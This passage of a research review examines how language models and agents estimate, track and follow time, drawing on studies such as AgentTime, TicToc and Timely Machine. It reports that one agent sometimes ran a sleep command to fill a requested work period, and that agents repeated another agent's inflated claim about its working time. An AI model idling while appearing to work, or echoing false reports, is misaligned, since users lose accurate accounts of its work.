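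The feedforward agent also made errors like people's. The spread of its answers grew with the interval, though somewhat less than proportionally, and the answers shifted toward the middle of the range. A system can therefore show the typical human pattern without a pacemaker or an accumulator, which weakens any argument that infers a clock in the brain from that pattern.

In another test, the researchers gave a recurrent network random weights and never trained it. The rest of the agent learned to use it for timing as well as it used a trained network. This fits the idea behind Karmarkar and Buonomano's model that a network with changing internal states already contains information about elapsed time, and learning only has to supply a way to read it.

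*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found something similar in a simulated grid world. A simple decoder reading the state of an untrained recurrent network could recover about half of the variation in how many steps had passed, and training the network raised that to 84 percent. In the same experiment, an agent whose memory the researchers erased at every step did far worse than one with its memory intact. When they gave the erased agent the step number, its performance rose by 24 percentage points and came within 5 points of the intact agent's. An external clock therefore replaced most of what memory had contributed on that task, though it would not on a task that required remembering places or people.

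So reward alone can produce a clock that wasn't designed into the system. But these agents kept receiving new frames while they waited, which text models don't. Deverett and colleagues' task ran at 60 frames a second, so counting frames was a way to measure time. A text model might imitate the gaze trick by writing filler text, but it would have to know how fast it was writing.

### The case for built-in rhythms

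Unlike most AI systems, brains also generate their own rhythms, even when nothing is happening. In *Clocks all the way down*, Jirsa (2026) asks whether this difference affects what a system can compute or is just a detail of how brains work. This question is a more testable version of the one van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis raised.

Jirsa proposes several functions for brain rhythms. They could control the flow of information by letting a signal through only if it arrives at the right point in a cycle. A network could keep several items in order by giving each its own fast cycle within a slower one. Rhythms could also control when the brain strengthens memories during rest. Because signals take different times to travel between neurons, the combinations of delays could let a network represent more than its connections alone would.

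To test the part about delays, Jirsa changed the delays in simulated networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do, while keeping every connection and its strength the same. Shuffling the delays preserved part of the networks' capacity to represent different patterns but badly damaged their ability to retrieve sequences. Removing the delays, so that signals arrived instantly, also destroyed the capacity to represent different patterns.

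The experiment shows that networks organised around delays depend on them, but not that intelligence does. Language models retrieve long sequences without such transmission delays, using information about each token's position instead. The decisive test would compare a system that has its own rhythms with one that does not, giving both the same resources. Jirsa sets out conditions for such a test and acknowledges that nobody has yet made the comparison, although the components exist. Retrieving sequences is also a different skill from judging duration, so a network with rhythms could do better on that test and still be unable to tell one minute from five.

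## How well do models predict, track and control their own running time?

A text model that knew how fast it writes could use the length of its own writing as a rough clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, by researchers at Monash University, proposes the Token-Time Hypothesis, which holds that models treat tokens as units of time and infer elapsed time from the length of a text. The researchers focused on the time models spend writing, because a user's typing speed varies far more than a model's writing speed.

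### Longer text, more time

In the first task, six open models each saw two conversations in which a chatbot had answered the same user message, one answer much longer than the other, and judged which answer had taken longer to generate. The prompt told the models to assume that a single chatbot had written both answers at a constant speed. Over 300 pairs, the models were right 67 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the prompt also stated the token counts, they were right 93 to 100 percent of the time.

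The models evidently connect longer text with more time. But a model can solve the whole task with the rule "the longer answer took longer", which requires no sense of how long a second is. The models also read these answers instead of writing them, so the task provides little evidence about whether they can track their own work.

A variation with false timestamps is more informative. The researchers added a log of when each answer started and finished, but altered the times so that the longer answer appeared to have taken less time. The correct response was now to go by the log and pick the shorter answer.

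| Model | Text only | Log favours the shorter answer | Same log, plus token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% | 83% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88% | 98% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 92% | 99% | 99% |

The last two are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They could subtract one timestamp from another and rely on the result. The other four did worse when also given the token counts, which were accurate but irrelevant. DeepSeek made its model by further training Llama-3.3-70B on examples of reasoning, so the difference between 40 and 94 percent comes from training and not from a new design, though the improvement was in reading timestamps.

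The researchers also tested whether models adjust their answers when a user is in a hurry. They put 2,017 questions to the same six models, with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." With the sentence, answers were shorter by an average of 11 percent on common-sense questions, 8 percent on school mathematics and 6 percent on graduate-level science. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets. On the science questions it rose for most models, by up to 4 percentage points, but 4 points is only about 8 of the 198 questions.

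*Discrete Minds* calls this "temporal empathy" but also offers a simpler explanation. Words like "quick" and "brief" appear in similar contexts, so a request for speed may prompt a shorter answer even if the model has no notion of elapsed time. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. An 11 percent cut is also modest for a user who claims that every second counts, since it shortens a 200-token answer by about 22 tokens.

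In the researchers' third experiment, a game called BombRush, the model searches for a hidden bomb on an 8-by-8 grid with walls, moving one square at a time. Before each move, it receives the map, the bomb's distance and direction, and the number of seconds left out of 300. Each token of its reasoning takes a fixed amount of time off this simulated countdown. To avoid putting wordier models at a disadvantage, the researchers set different rates, from 0.005 seconds a token for QwQ-32B, which writes at length, to 0.166 for the terse Qwen2.5-72B.

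Of the four models that played, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per move as time ran down, but all four wrote more per move on average than in an untimed version of the game. They had little need to write less, because a model that ignored the countdown would normally finish with time left. At its usual length of reasoning, each model would take about 10 to 12 seconds a move, and the game ended after 20 moves even if time remained. Time ran out in at most 6 percent of any model's games.

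In a harder version, the bomb moved and a model could make up to 30 moves. The bomb no longer sent a continuous signal, so a model had to choose between spending a turn to locate it and moving on old information. Time ran out in 10 percent of QwQ-32B's games and 24 to 30 percent of the other models' games. QwQ-32B's written reasoning mentioned the trade-off between length and time in about half of cases, up from 7 percent in the easier version. Both versions displayed the remaining seconds, so BombRush tests whether a model reacts to a clock, not whether it can do without one.

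### Estimates in seconds

Garikaparthi asked each of four models to estimate how many seconds a task would take it, then timed the model doing the task. The 68 tasks ranged from answering factual questions to writing a program that matches patterns in text, and models typically took between 1 and 90 seconds on each.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Mean of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time |
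|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | 0.18 |

His headline finding, that estimates overshoot the actual time by four to seven times, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The small open models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B guessed too low on more than half of the tasks. Their mean ratios of estimated to actual time are above 1 only because a few very high estimates outweigh many low ones. An estimate can be twenty times too long, but the ratio can never fall below zero. The data therefore don't show that language models in general overestimate how long they take.

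A correlation of 1 would mean that estimates rise exactly in step with actual times, and 0 would mean no such relationship. GPT-5's estimates were fairly good at separating longer tasks from shorter ones, but they were on the wrong scale. The two open models' estimates had no statistically reliable correlation with the actual times.

GPT-5's estimates became more accurate when Garikaparthi set it to reason more. Its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at the lowest setting to 3.8 times at the highest. He attributes this to the tasks taking longer, which brought the actual times closer to the model's estimates. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode made it write three to five times as much, but its estimates did not rise as much, so the median ratio of estimate to actual fell from 0.78 to 0.59.

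Models also misjudged how long tasks had taken when asked afterwards. Without seeing timestamps, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took about 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took about 19. In a separate test with six longer jobs, GPT-4o failed four after running for about ten minutes on each. It later estimated that these had taken roughly half a minute or less, although its predictions beforehand had been within a factor of 2.5. A model that habitually answers in minutes will sometimes be right about a job that takes minutes, so one accurate estimate is weak evidence that it can judge time.

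Garikaparthi also told GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates had been. Its estimates were too high by an average factor of 13.2 on five tasks before this feedback and 2.3 on five different tasks afterwards. Because the tasks changed, it is hard to say how much the feedback helped, and individual estimates were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

### What eleven pairs can show

A model that cannot estimate seconds may still be able to tell which of two tasks will take it longer. When Garikaparthi picked pairs of tasks at random, models were almost always right. He considered this test too easy because one task often took two to four times as long as the other, so he put together 26 harder pairs. On these, the four models scored between 46 and 58 percent, close to guessing. The easy pairs may matter more for scheduling, since it helps little to know which of two nearly equal jobs is slightly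 faster.

Eleven of the hard pairs were meant to be counter-intuitive, with the task labelled as harder taking less time. GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right. Garikaparthi takes this as a sign that it judges duration by apparent difficulty, and reports that the result is significantly worse than chance, with $p = 0.033$. This figure is the probability of getting 2 or fewer right by tossing a coin for each pair. There are $2^{11} = 2048$ equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. One has no right answers, 11 have exactly one, and 55 have exactly two, so

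$$P(X \le 2) = \frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2048} = \frac{67}{2048} \approx 0.033$$

With one more right answer, the probability would have been $232/2048$, or 0.11, and the result would not have been significant. Four models took the test, and if all four had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would do this badly would be about 12 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5's true success rate on such pairs is about 2 to 52 percent, which just includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

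Some of the pairs were also almost ties, such as one where the tasks took 8.3 and 8.4 seconds. In another, the task labeled faster had the longer listed time, 3.85 seconds against 3.72, because Garikaparthi chose the correct answer by a majority of six runs. Other pairs had a clear gap, such as 4.7 against 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 may well have relied on apparent difficulty, but a handful of pairs is too few to establish that, and the other three models scored about 50 percent on the same set.

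### Working for a requested time

Garikaparthi's tasks were short, and his models are now old. AgentTime, the set of tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, covers newer agents and tasks that last up to several days. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing collections and include science questions, programming, office software and AI research. It measures duration-following, forecasting (predicting how long a task will take) and retrospection (estimating afterwards how long it took).

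The main experiments compare three agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, and Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. All three could check the time. To test duration-following, each agent attempted every task three times, starting fresh each time, and was also told to work for the full length of a stated period. The requested durations for a task usually rose in fourfold steps, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and ranged from 1 minute to 60 hours across all tasks. A timer that the agents could not see or alter recorded how long they worked.

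The researchers summarise the errors as a typical factor, which they call the deviation. If $R_i$ is the requested time for run $i$ and $T_i$ the actual time, the deviation over $N$ runs is

$$D = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\ln\frac{T_i}{R_i}\right|\right)$$

Suppose an agent receives three requests to work for an hour and works for 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Its running times are off by factors of 2, 1 and 2. The deviation is the cube root of $2 \times 1 \times 2$, about 1.59, and a perfect agent would score 1. Averaging the three running times would give 70 minutes and make the agent look much more accurate than it was, because the short run partly cancels the long one.

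| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Deviation from the request | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Growth in running time when the request grows 16-fold | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Deviation of forecasts | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Deviation of retrospective estimates without time cues | about 2.6 | 5.4 | about 2.6 |

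Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on short requests, where a 5 percent margin allows only a few seconds of error (less than 4 seconds on a 75-second request). Fable usually ran over on the shortest request for each task, with a median of 1.8 times the requested time, and usually stopped early on the longest, with a median of 0.3 times.

This resembles the human tendency to stretch short intervals and shrink long ones, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give the simpler explanation that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs. The within-task slope $\beta$ shows how closely running time follows the requested time $R$ when the task stays the same. Running time grows in proportion to $R^{\beta}$, so with a slope of 1, doubling the request doubles the running time, and with a slope of 0, the request has no effect. A 16-fold increase in the request multiplies Fable's running time by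 $16^{0.24}$, or about 1.9, and Astra's by $16^{0.90}$, or about 12.

Comparing runs of the same task matters because the researchers asked for longer runs on harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Pooling all the tasks makes Fable's slope appear to be 0.59. The slope also depended on the kind of work. It was 0.77 on five open-ended collections, where an agent can always improve a program or build more of it, and 0.16 on the other thirteen. On one programming puzzle, Fable worked longer when asked to but always stopped far too early, after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150.

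Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, so the software around them could have caused the difference. To check, the researchers ran each model in the other's harness on 34 of the tasks. Fable was on time in 5 percent of runs in Claude Code and 1 percent in Codex. Astra was on time in 27 percent of runs in Claude Code and 61 percent in Codex. The models' slopes differed by about 0.7 in either harness, while switching harnesses changed a model's slope by only about 0.15.

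The swapped runs also went through a different provider's servers. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's runs in its usual harness through that provider, Astra was on time in 7, down from 12. Slower service may therefore explain some of Astra's decline in punctuality in Claude Code, though the large gap between the two models remains.

### Filling the time

An agent can finish on time without spending the time on the task. The researchers read transcripts of 49 of Astra's on-time runs, leaving out the simple question-answering tasks. Near the end of 11 runs, Astra was still improving the result or running something the task required. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command to wait until the time was up. In a wider set of 158 Astra runs that included question-answering tasks, 9 percent ended in sleep and 47 percent in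 re-checking.

Re-checking can be useful, and some tasks leave little else to do. Asked to work on one science question for 75 seconds, Fable had an answer after about 20 and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. A person told to spend an hour on a ten-minute form might do much the same. Sleeping is harder to defend, because the instruction was to work for the whole period, and a user who saw only the finishing time would think the agent had worked throughout.

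Extra time usually did not improve the result. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but each agent scored the same at both lengths on almost two thirds of tasks and scored higher with the longer time on only about a quarter. Astra worked about twelve times as long when asked for the longer time and improved on 23 percent of tasks. Many of the tasks are marked only right or wrong, so an answer that is already correct cannot score higher.

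Finishing on time generally had little relation to success. On tasks where the researchers could grade all three agents, Fable averaged 54.6 percent and Sol 55.6 percent, even though Sol was on time nearly ten times as often. There were exceptions, such as a desktop task on which Fable scored 36 percent when asked to take 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to take an hour.

### Looking ahead

The researchers asked each agent to forecast how long a task would take it, then timed it in a separate run without a time instruction. Most forecasts were too long: 63 percent of Fable's, 66 percent of Astra's and 83 percent of Sol's. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

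Astra followed time requests far more closely than the other models, but its forecasts of its own running time were slightly worse than Fable's. Checking a clock helps a model follow a time request but doesn't help it forecast its running time.

An agent can also look accurate by coincidence. In earlier experiments, described in the project's blog post *your agents are not time aware*, two older agents had to rebuild programs from scratch, and both usually predicted about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Claude Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to take about that long, averaging 85 minutes against a predicted 99. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average but took only 17.5. By contrast, the forecasts of the three agents in the main AgentTime experiments rose roughly in proportion to the actual running times.

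When the researchers asked instead how long a skilled professional would take, Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1, gave estimates about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol gave estimates about three times as long. The models' overestimates for themselves therefore do not simply repeat human working times. Both models had apparently learned that they work faster than people, but not how much faster.

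Agents make the opposite error when predicting token use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents asked to predict their token use before starting a task systematically guessed too low. An agent that underestimates its token use and overestimates its running time is in effect assuming that it writes much more slowly than it does. The experiments on time and tokens used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the observation in *your agents are not time aware* that agents tend to underestimate their own speed.

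### Looking back, with and without cues

Retrospection ought to be easier, because the evidence is in the transcript. For 23 tasks, the researchers took sessions that an agent had finished and asked it how long the work had taken. They did this under five conditions that left the agent with less and less information:

1. a tool that reported the elapsed time
2. the usual tools
3. no tools, but the original session
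4. a reconstructed transcript of the session
5. a reconstructed transcript with timestamps and other time cues removed

The elapsed-time tool made the answers almost exact. Estimates changed little over the next three conditions, then became much worse when the cues disappeared. Sol's deviation rose fivefold, from 1.07 to 5.38, while Astra's rose about 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold.

Every transcript that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained time cues, though nobody had added them on purpose. Testing software prints how many seconds it ran, file listings show when files last changed, and agents write remarks such as "this should take about ten minutes." Many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. So an agent that appears to remember how long it worked may be subtracting one clock reading from another.

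The transcripts in the last condition, where the time cues were removed, also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, which was present in the other conditions. Reasoning is nearly all of the work on a hard science question, so the model lost most of the evidence that it had worked for long. These questions account for much of the increase in error. Without them, the deviations after cue removal were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Astra also gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies until the researchers asked again for a best estimate, and declining to answer was arguably the right response.

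Even without timestamps, the length of a transcript gives some indication of how long the work took. In an early study of 200 runs in Claude Code, the number of visible events in a session had a correlation of 0.91 with its running time, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own estimates. In Codex, the correlations were much lower, at 0.52 and 0.48. Counting events therefore did at least as well as asking the agent. *your agents are not time aware* reports that agents' estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with running time after controlling for transcript length. Timestamps in the transcript could explain this remaining correlation.

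Agents can also adopt one another's wrong time estimates. The same post describes AI Village, an ongoing project in which several agents work together on computers. One agent said it had worked for more than 80 minutes when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it. More generally, after an agent had seen another's estimate, its own guess tended to be within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases where it had not.

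### Sensing time, reading it and acting on it

These experiments help to separate three possible reasons an agent misses a deadline: its unaided sense of time is poor, it reads time cues badly, or time instructions have little effect on what it does.

Astra's punctuality does not seem to come from a better unaided sense of time. Astra was on time in 63 percent of runs and Fable in 4 percent, yet their typical errors were about the same size once the researchers removed the cues. The retrospective test compared them on only 23 tasks, so it could have missed a small difference in unaided timing, but a small difference could not explain such a large gap in punctuality.

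The most likely explanation for Fable's lateness is that finishing the task usually outweighs the time instruction in determining when it stops. An inability to read a clock is not the main cause. With the cues in place, Fable's retrospective estimates were wrong by a typical factor of roughly 1.4, much less than the 2.86 by which it missed time requests. It also worked longer on request when a task was open-ended.

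Some of Fable's errors, however, came from checking the clock too late. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable in Codex reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It wrote that it was checking "so I can pace this" against the requested time, and it answered after 15 minutes. The agent had a working clock and was evidently trying to follow the instruction, but it started counting only from that first check.

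Premise 3 of the argument against general intelligence, that current models lack reliable judgement of time, is therefore only partly true. The evidence supports it well for unaided timing and for predicting how long a job will take. It is mostly false for retrospective estimates with ordinary cues. Whether it holds for working to a requested time depends on the model.

It is uncertain how far the AgentTime results apply to other systems. The main experiments cover three agents from two companies, each run once at each requested duration, with a single wording of the instruction. All the agents ran at their highest reasoning setting, which makes short requests harder to meet. Only four tasks involved requests longer than 8.3 hours. Running time also depends on how fast the provider's servers respond. The median step took 25 seconds with Astra in Claude Code, so three such steps would use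 up a 75-second request.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models could learn to control their running time from training that emphasises instructions about duration. This would explain why Astra is so much more punctual than Fable despite having no better unaided sense of time. They did not test the explanation and had no access to either company's training data. The two models also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train only one of two copies of the same model to follow duration instructions.

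## Does giving a model a clock solve the problem?

The simplest remedy for a model's poor sense of time is to tell it the time. A harness can print the time beside every message, show a countdown, or offer a timer for the model to check. This fixes failures caused by missing information about time. But an agent can also have the time in its context and ignore it, or take account of it and still choose the wrong action. Any of these three failures can lead to a missed deadline. Adding a clock helps to tell them apart, because an error that remains must have a cause other than missing information.

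### A countdown for negotiators

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal and colleagues tested a countdown on pairs of agents, a hiring manager and a candidate, negotiating a job offer. They had to settle seven topics, including salary, start date and vacation. Each agent had a private table of points, and the tables left room for trades. Vacation was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,200 to the manager, while the start date was worth up to 1,200 to the candidate and 4,000 to the manager. Either agent could also walk away for an outside option worth 4,500 points.

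Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to close a deal. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, and both agents' instructions stated this rule. In the control runs, the agents learned the total time once, at the start. In the other runs, each incoming message also began with a note such as "137 seconds left". The agents ran on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model ChatGPT used at the time. They closed 12 of 300 deals without the countdown and 97 of 300 with it.

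The offers hardly changed with the countdown, but the odds that an agent accepted one were about six times higher, after controlling for the deadline and the number of points on offer.

When the researchers limited the number of messages instead of the time, the same model closed 98 to 100 percent of deals, whether the limit was five messages or nine. The model could evidently bargain, but a message limit is an easier constraint than a time limit because a long message counts the same as a short one.

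The control agents could have worked out roughly how much time was left. At 150 words a minute, speech takes one second for every 2.5 words, so after $W$ words

$$\text{time left} \approx T - \frac{W}{2.5}$$

where $T$ is the limit in seconds. Their messages averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds each. A limit of 240 seconds therefore left room for about six messages, 300 seconds for eight, and 360 seconds for nine. These are message limits under which the model almost always reached a deal, so one division would have turned the hard problem into the easy one. The estimate is slightly generous because it leaves out the seconds the model spends generating each message. Even so, the control agents had most of the information they needed and did not use it.

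### Reminders, arithmetic and urgency

To test whether the agents had lost track of a deadline they had seen only once, Sehgal and colleagues repeated the total time limit at every turn without saying how much was left. In a separate experiment, they told the agents to do the calculation above before each message. The table shows the share of deals closed, with fresh control and countdown runs for each experiment.

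| Model | Added instruction | Limit stated once | With the instruction | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | Calculate time left | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Calculate time left | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | Calculate time left | 16% | 14% | 35% |

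GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own rough calculation than with an exact countdown. For this model, having to think about the time before acting probably mattered more than having an accurate figure. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when told to calculate. The simulated speech delay does not explain this, because even without the delay GPT-5-mini closed only 21 to 60 percent of deals when it had to calculate, compared with at least 95 percent in the control runs. The researchers do not know why it did worse.

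GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents closed even more deals when they saw the words "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" at every turn than they did with the countdown. The message never changed, so it couldn't tell them how much time had passed. It presumably makes agents more willing to settle, which would be a drawback in a negotiation where holding out leads to a better deal.

The countdown's effect also varied between models. It produced a statistically reliable improvement in five of the ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 rose from 45 to 72 percent, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off stayed at about 31 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off closed no deals with or without the countdown, and Sehgal and colleagues suspect it was simply weak at bargaining.

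Another possible explanation is the length of its messages, which averaged 208 words, or 83 seconds of simulated speech. A four-minute negotiation had room for fewer than three of them. With the countdown, the average fell only to 200 words. The standard version of GPT-5.1 was just as wordy. It also barely shortened its messages when given the countdown, and closed 3 percent of deals with it. GPT-5 instead lost time by writing about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each message, a delay that would matter in any live setting.

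These results come from short role-plays with models from 2025, and no people played the game under the same limits. In a second, harder scenario, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed at most 5 percent of deals even with the countdown, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends.

### Deciding when to look again

A negotiator's deadline is fixed, but an assistant often has to judge for itself whether something it looked up earlier is still true. To test this, Cheng and colleagues wrote TicToc, a dataset of conversations covering 76 scenarios, from stock-market order books to recorded property deeds.

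Every conversation appears three times, with different gaps before the user's final question. The gaps average 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours in fast-changing scenarios, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months in slow-changing ones. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again in each case.

The researchers score a model by how often it agrees with these judgements:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{A} + \frac{b}{B}\right)$$

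Here $A$ is the number of cases in which people would look again, and the model also looks again in $a$ of them. $B$ is the number in which people would answer directly, and the model also answers directly in $b$ of them. Suppose $A$ is 100 and $B$ is 200. A model that never looks again agrees with people in 200 of 300 cases, or 67 percent, but its alignment is only $\frac{1}{2}(0 + 1)$, or 50 percent. A model that looks again in 60 of the 100 cases and answers directly in 140 of the 200 also agrees with people 67 percent of the time, but its alignment is $\frac{1}{2}(0.6 + 0.7)$, or 65 percent, about the best score any of the 18 models achieved.

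Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical, so scores near 50 percent are unavoidable. With timestamps, most models looked again more often both where people would and where people would not, though they should have done so less often in the second case. They also looked again more often in longer conversations, even when the researchers compared gaps of similar length, so they may have been treating the number of turns as a sign of how much time had passed.

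Most models did no better when the harness subtracted the timestamps for them and printed, for example, "2 minutes passed". The few that improved gained at most 4 percentage points, so subtraction was not the main difficulty. The reasoning traces of Qwen3 models suggest that they made little use of the time. Only 1 to 3 percent of the traces contained a timestamp, and only 9 to 16 percent contained any word related to time.

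The models did not always act on their reasoning either. In a quarter of cases, the small Qwen3-1.7B ended its reasoning with a decision to answer directly, but then looked the information up anyway. This happened about 2 percent of the time for Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters.

Cheng and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

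Further training worked better. The researchers trained five open models with at most 8 billion parameters using preference training, which makes the response people prefer more likely and the rejected one less likely. They required a wider gap between the two when the human judges agreed more strongly. After one pass through examples from 50 scenarios, all five models improved greatly on the 26 scenarios kept for testing. But the same process generated the training and test conversations, so the gains might be smaller in ordinary use.

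### Newer models still stumble

The models in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better at obtaining the time. For *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 940 responses from five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. In one scenario, a user books a health check for May 6, and the assistant's notes say to fast and rest beforehand. On June 5, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The notes are unchanged, and nothing records whether the user went for the check.

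A good reply would recognise that the appointment date has passed and ask what happened. When the prompt did not include the current date, the agents reliably checked a clock tool. They often noted in their reasoning that the appointment was in the past, but many still told the user to prepare for it.

Putting the current date in the prompt reduced this error, and the error disappeared when the harness also supplied a line stating the current date, the appointment date and whether the appointment had passed. But agents that stopped treating the appointment as upcoming often assumed that the user had attended it. Su and colleagues count that as a mistake too, since the user might have missed or moved the appointment. A harness can't determine the outcome from the date if nobody recorded it.

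Stronger agents also make timing mistakes on more complicated jobs. *Words to World* (2026) tests agents in physical environments, where they have to combine immediate actions with later ones. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, met all the timing requirements on 10 of the 15 tasks that had them, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models, running in Codex, each did so on 8. Opus 5 did worse in two other harnesses, Pi and Hermes. In some Hermes runs, the agent never set up the later actions, so a clock would not have helped.

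### Training against a deadline

Developers can also train a model to check a clock and act on the time. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Timely Machine*, with limits set in seconds instead of tokens. If a tool takes 50 seconds to respond, a ten-minute limit allows at most 12 uses, no matter how little the model writes.

The best choice of model can depend on how quickly the environment responds. In a text adventure game that responded instantly, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters beat versions with 14 and 32 billion under time limits of 50 to 120 seconds, because it could make more moves. When the game took about 50 seconds to respond to each move, all the models made a similar number of moves and the largest did best.

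The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model in two stages. It first learned from a million worked examples in which a larger model solved problems under various time limits with a timer. It then practised by trial and reward. With $t$ for the time taken and $T$ for the limit, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t > T \\ f & \text{if } t \le T \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ f + r + \lambda \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right) & \text{if } t \le T \text{ and the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

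where $f$ is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the required format, $r$ is the reward for accuracy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last term. The sine is 0.71 when the model uses half its time, 0.99 at nine tenths and 1 at the limit. Using the last tenth therefore gains almost nothing, while a slight overrun loses everything, so the safest strategy is to finish a little early. The formula also pays more for a correct answer that takes longer, which could encourage a model to fill time as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did.

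During this practice, the researchers multiplied the reported writing time by varying amounts to imitate faster and slower computers, so a model had to read the timer rather than memorise how many seconds a token takes.

Ma and colleagues then gave each model 75 percent of the time it had taken on the same question without a limit. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model finished on time on AIME (contest mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MATH (easier competition problems).

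| Training | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Worked examples | 47% | 48% | 56% |
| Worked examples, then ordinary practice | 33% | 46% | 48% |
| Worked examples, then practice with deadlines | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. The AIME percentages appear to come from a set of 30 problems. If so, practice with deadlines added only two more on-time answers. Ordinary practice, which rewarded correct answers regardless of time, undid most of the gain on AIME and all of it on MATH (third row). If commercial training has the same effect, it could help explain why capable models are often poor at meeting deadlines.

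When late answers counted as wrong, the fully trained model was more accurate than the original on all three sets. On MATH, for example, it scored 52 percent, up from 42. It still missed 44 to 48 percent of its deadlines. It also outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four machine-learning tasks, but its training included many data-science examples, so better timing may not be the reason.

The other models' results show that checking the time and finishing on time are separate skills. GPT-5.1 used the timer on only 8 percent of MATH questions and finished 34 percent on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it on every question in all three sets. It finished 75 percent of MATH questions on time but only 33 percent of AIME questions, where it kept reasoning past the limit.

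### A clock inside the network

Timers and timestamps reach a model as text. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested whether elapsed time could instead enter the network's internal calculations directly. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, left its original weights unchanged, and trained additional weights equal to about 0.3 percent of the total.

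Their system first converts the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers. Thirty are sines and cosines that vary at different rates, from seconds to weeks, and the last is a logarithm that always grows with time. At many points in the network, these numbers then adjust the model's internal state $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \odot (\gamma \odot h + \beta)$$

$\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the elapsed time, $\alpha$ is learned and controls the strength of the adjustment, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Because $\alpha$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves as it did before the adjustment was added.

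Each test question has a written situation, a hidden elapsed time, and four possible answers. For example, if a stored result stays valid for an hour, the model should reuse it after 30 minutes and refresh it after two hours.

| How the model received the time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden input, true time | 93% |
| Hidden input set to zero | 55% |
| Hidden input, time from another question | 33% |
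| Written timestamp, no extra training | 37% |
| No time, no extra training | 37% |
| Written timestamp, with extra training | 99% |

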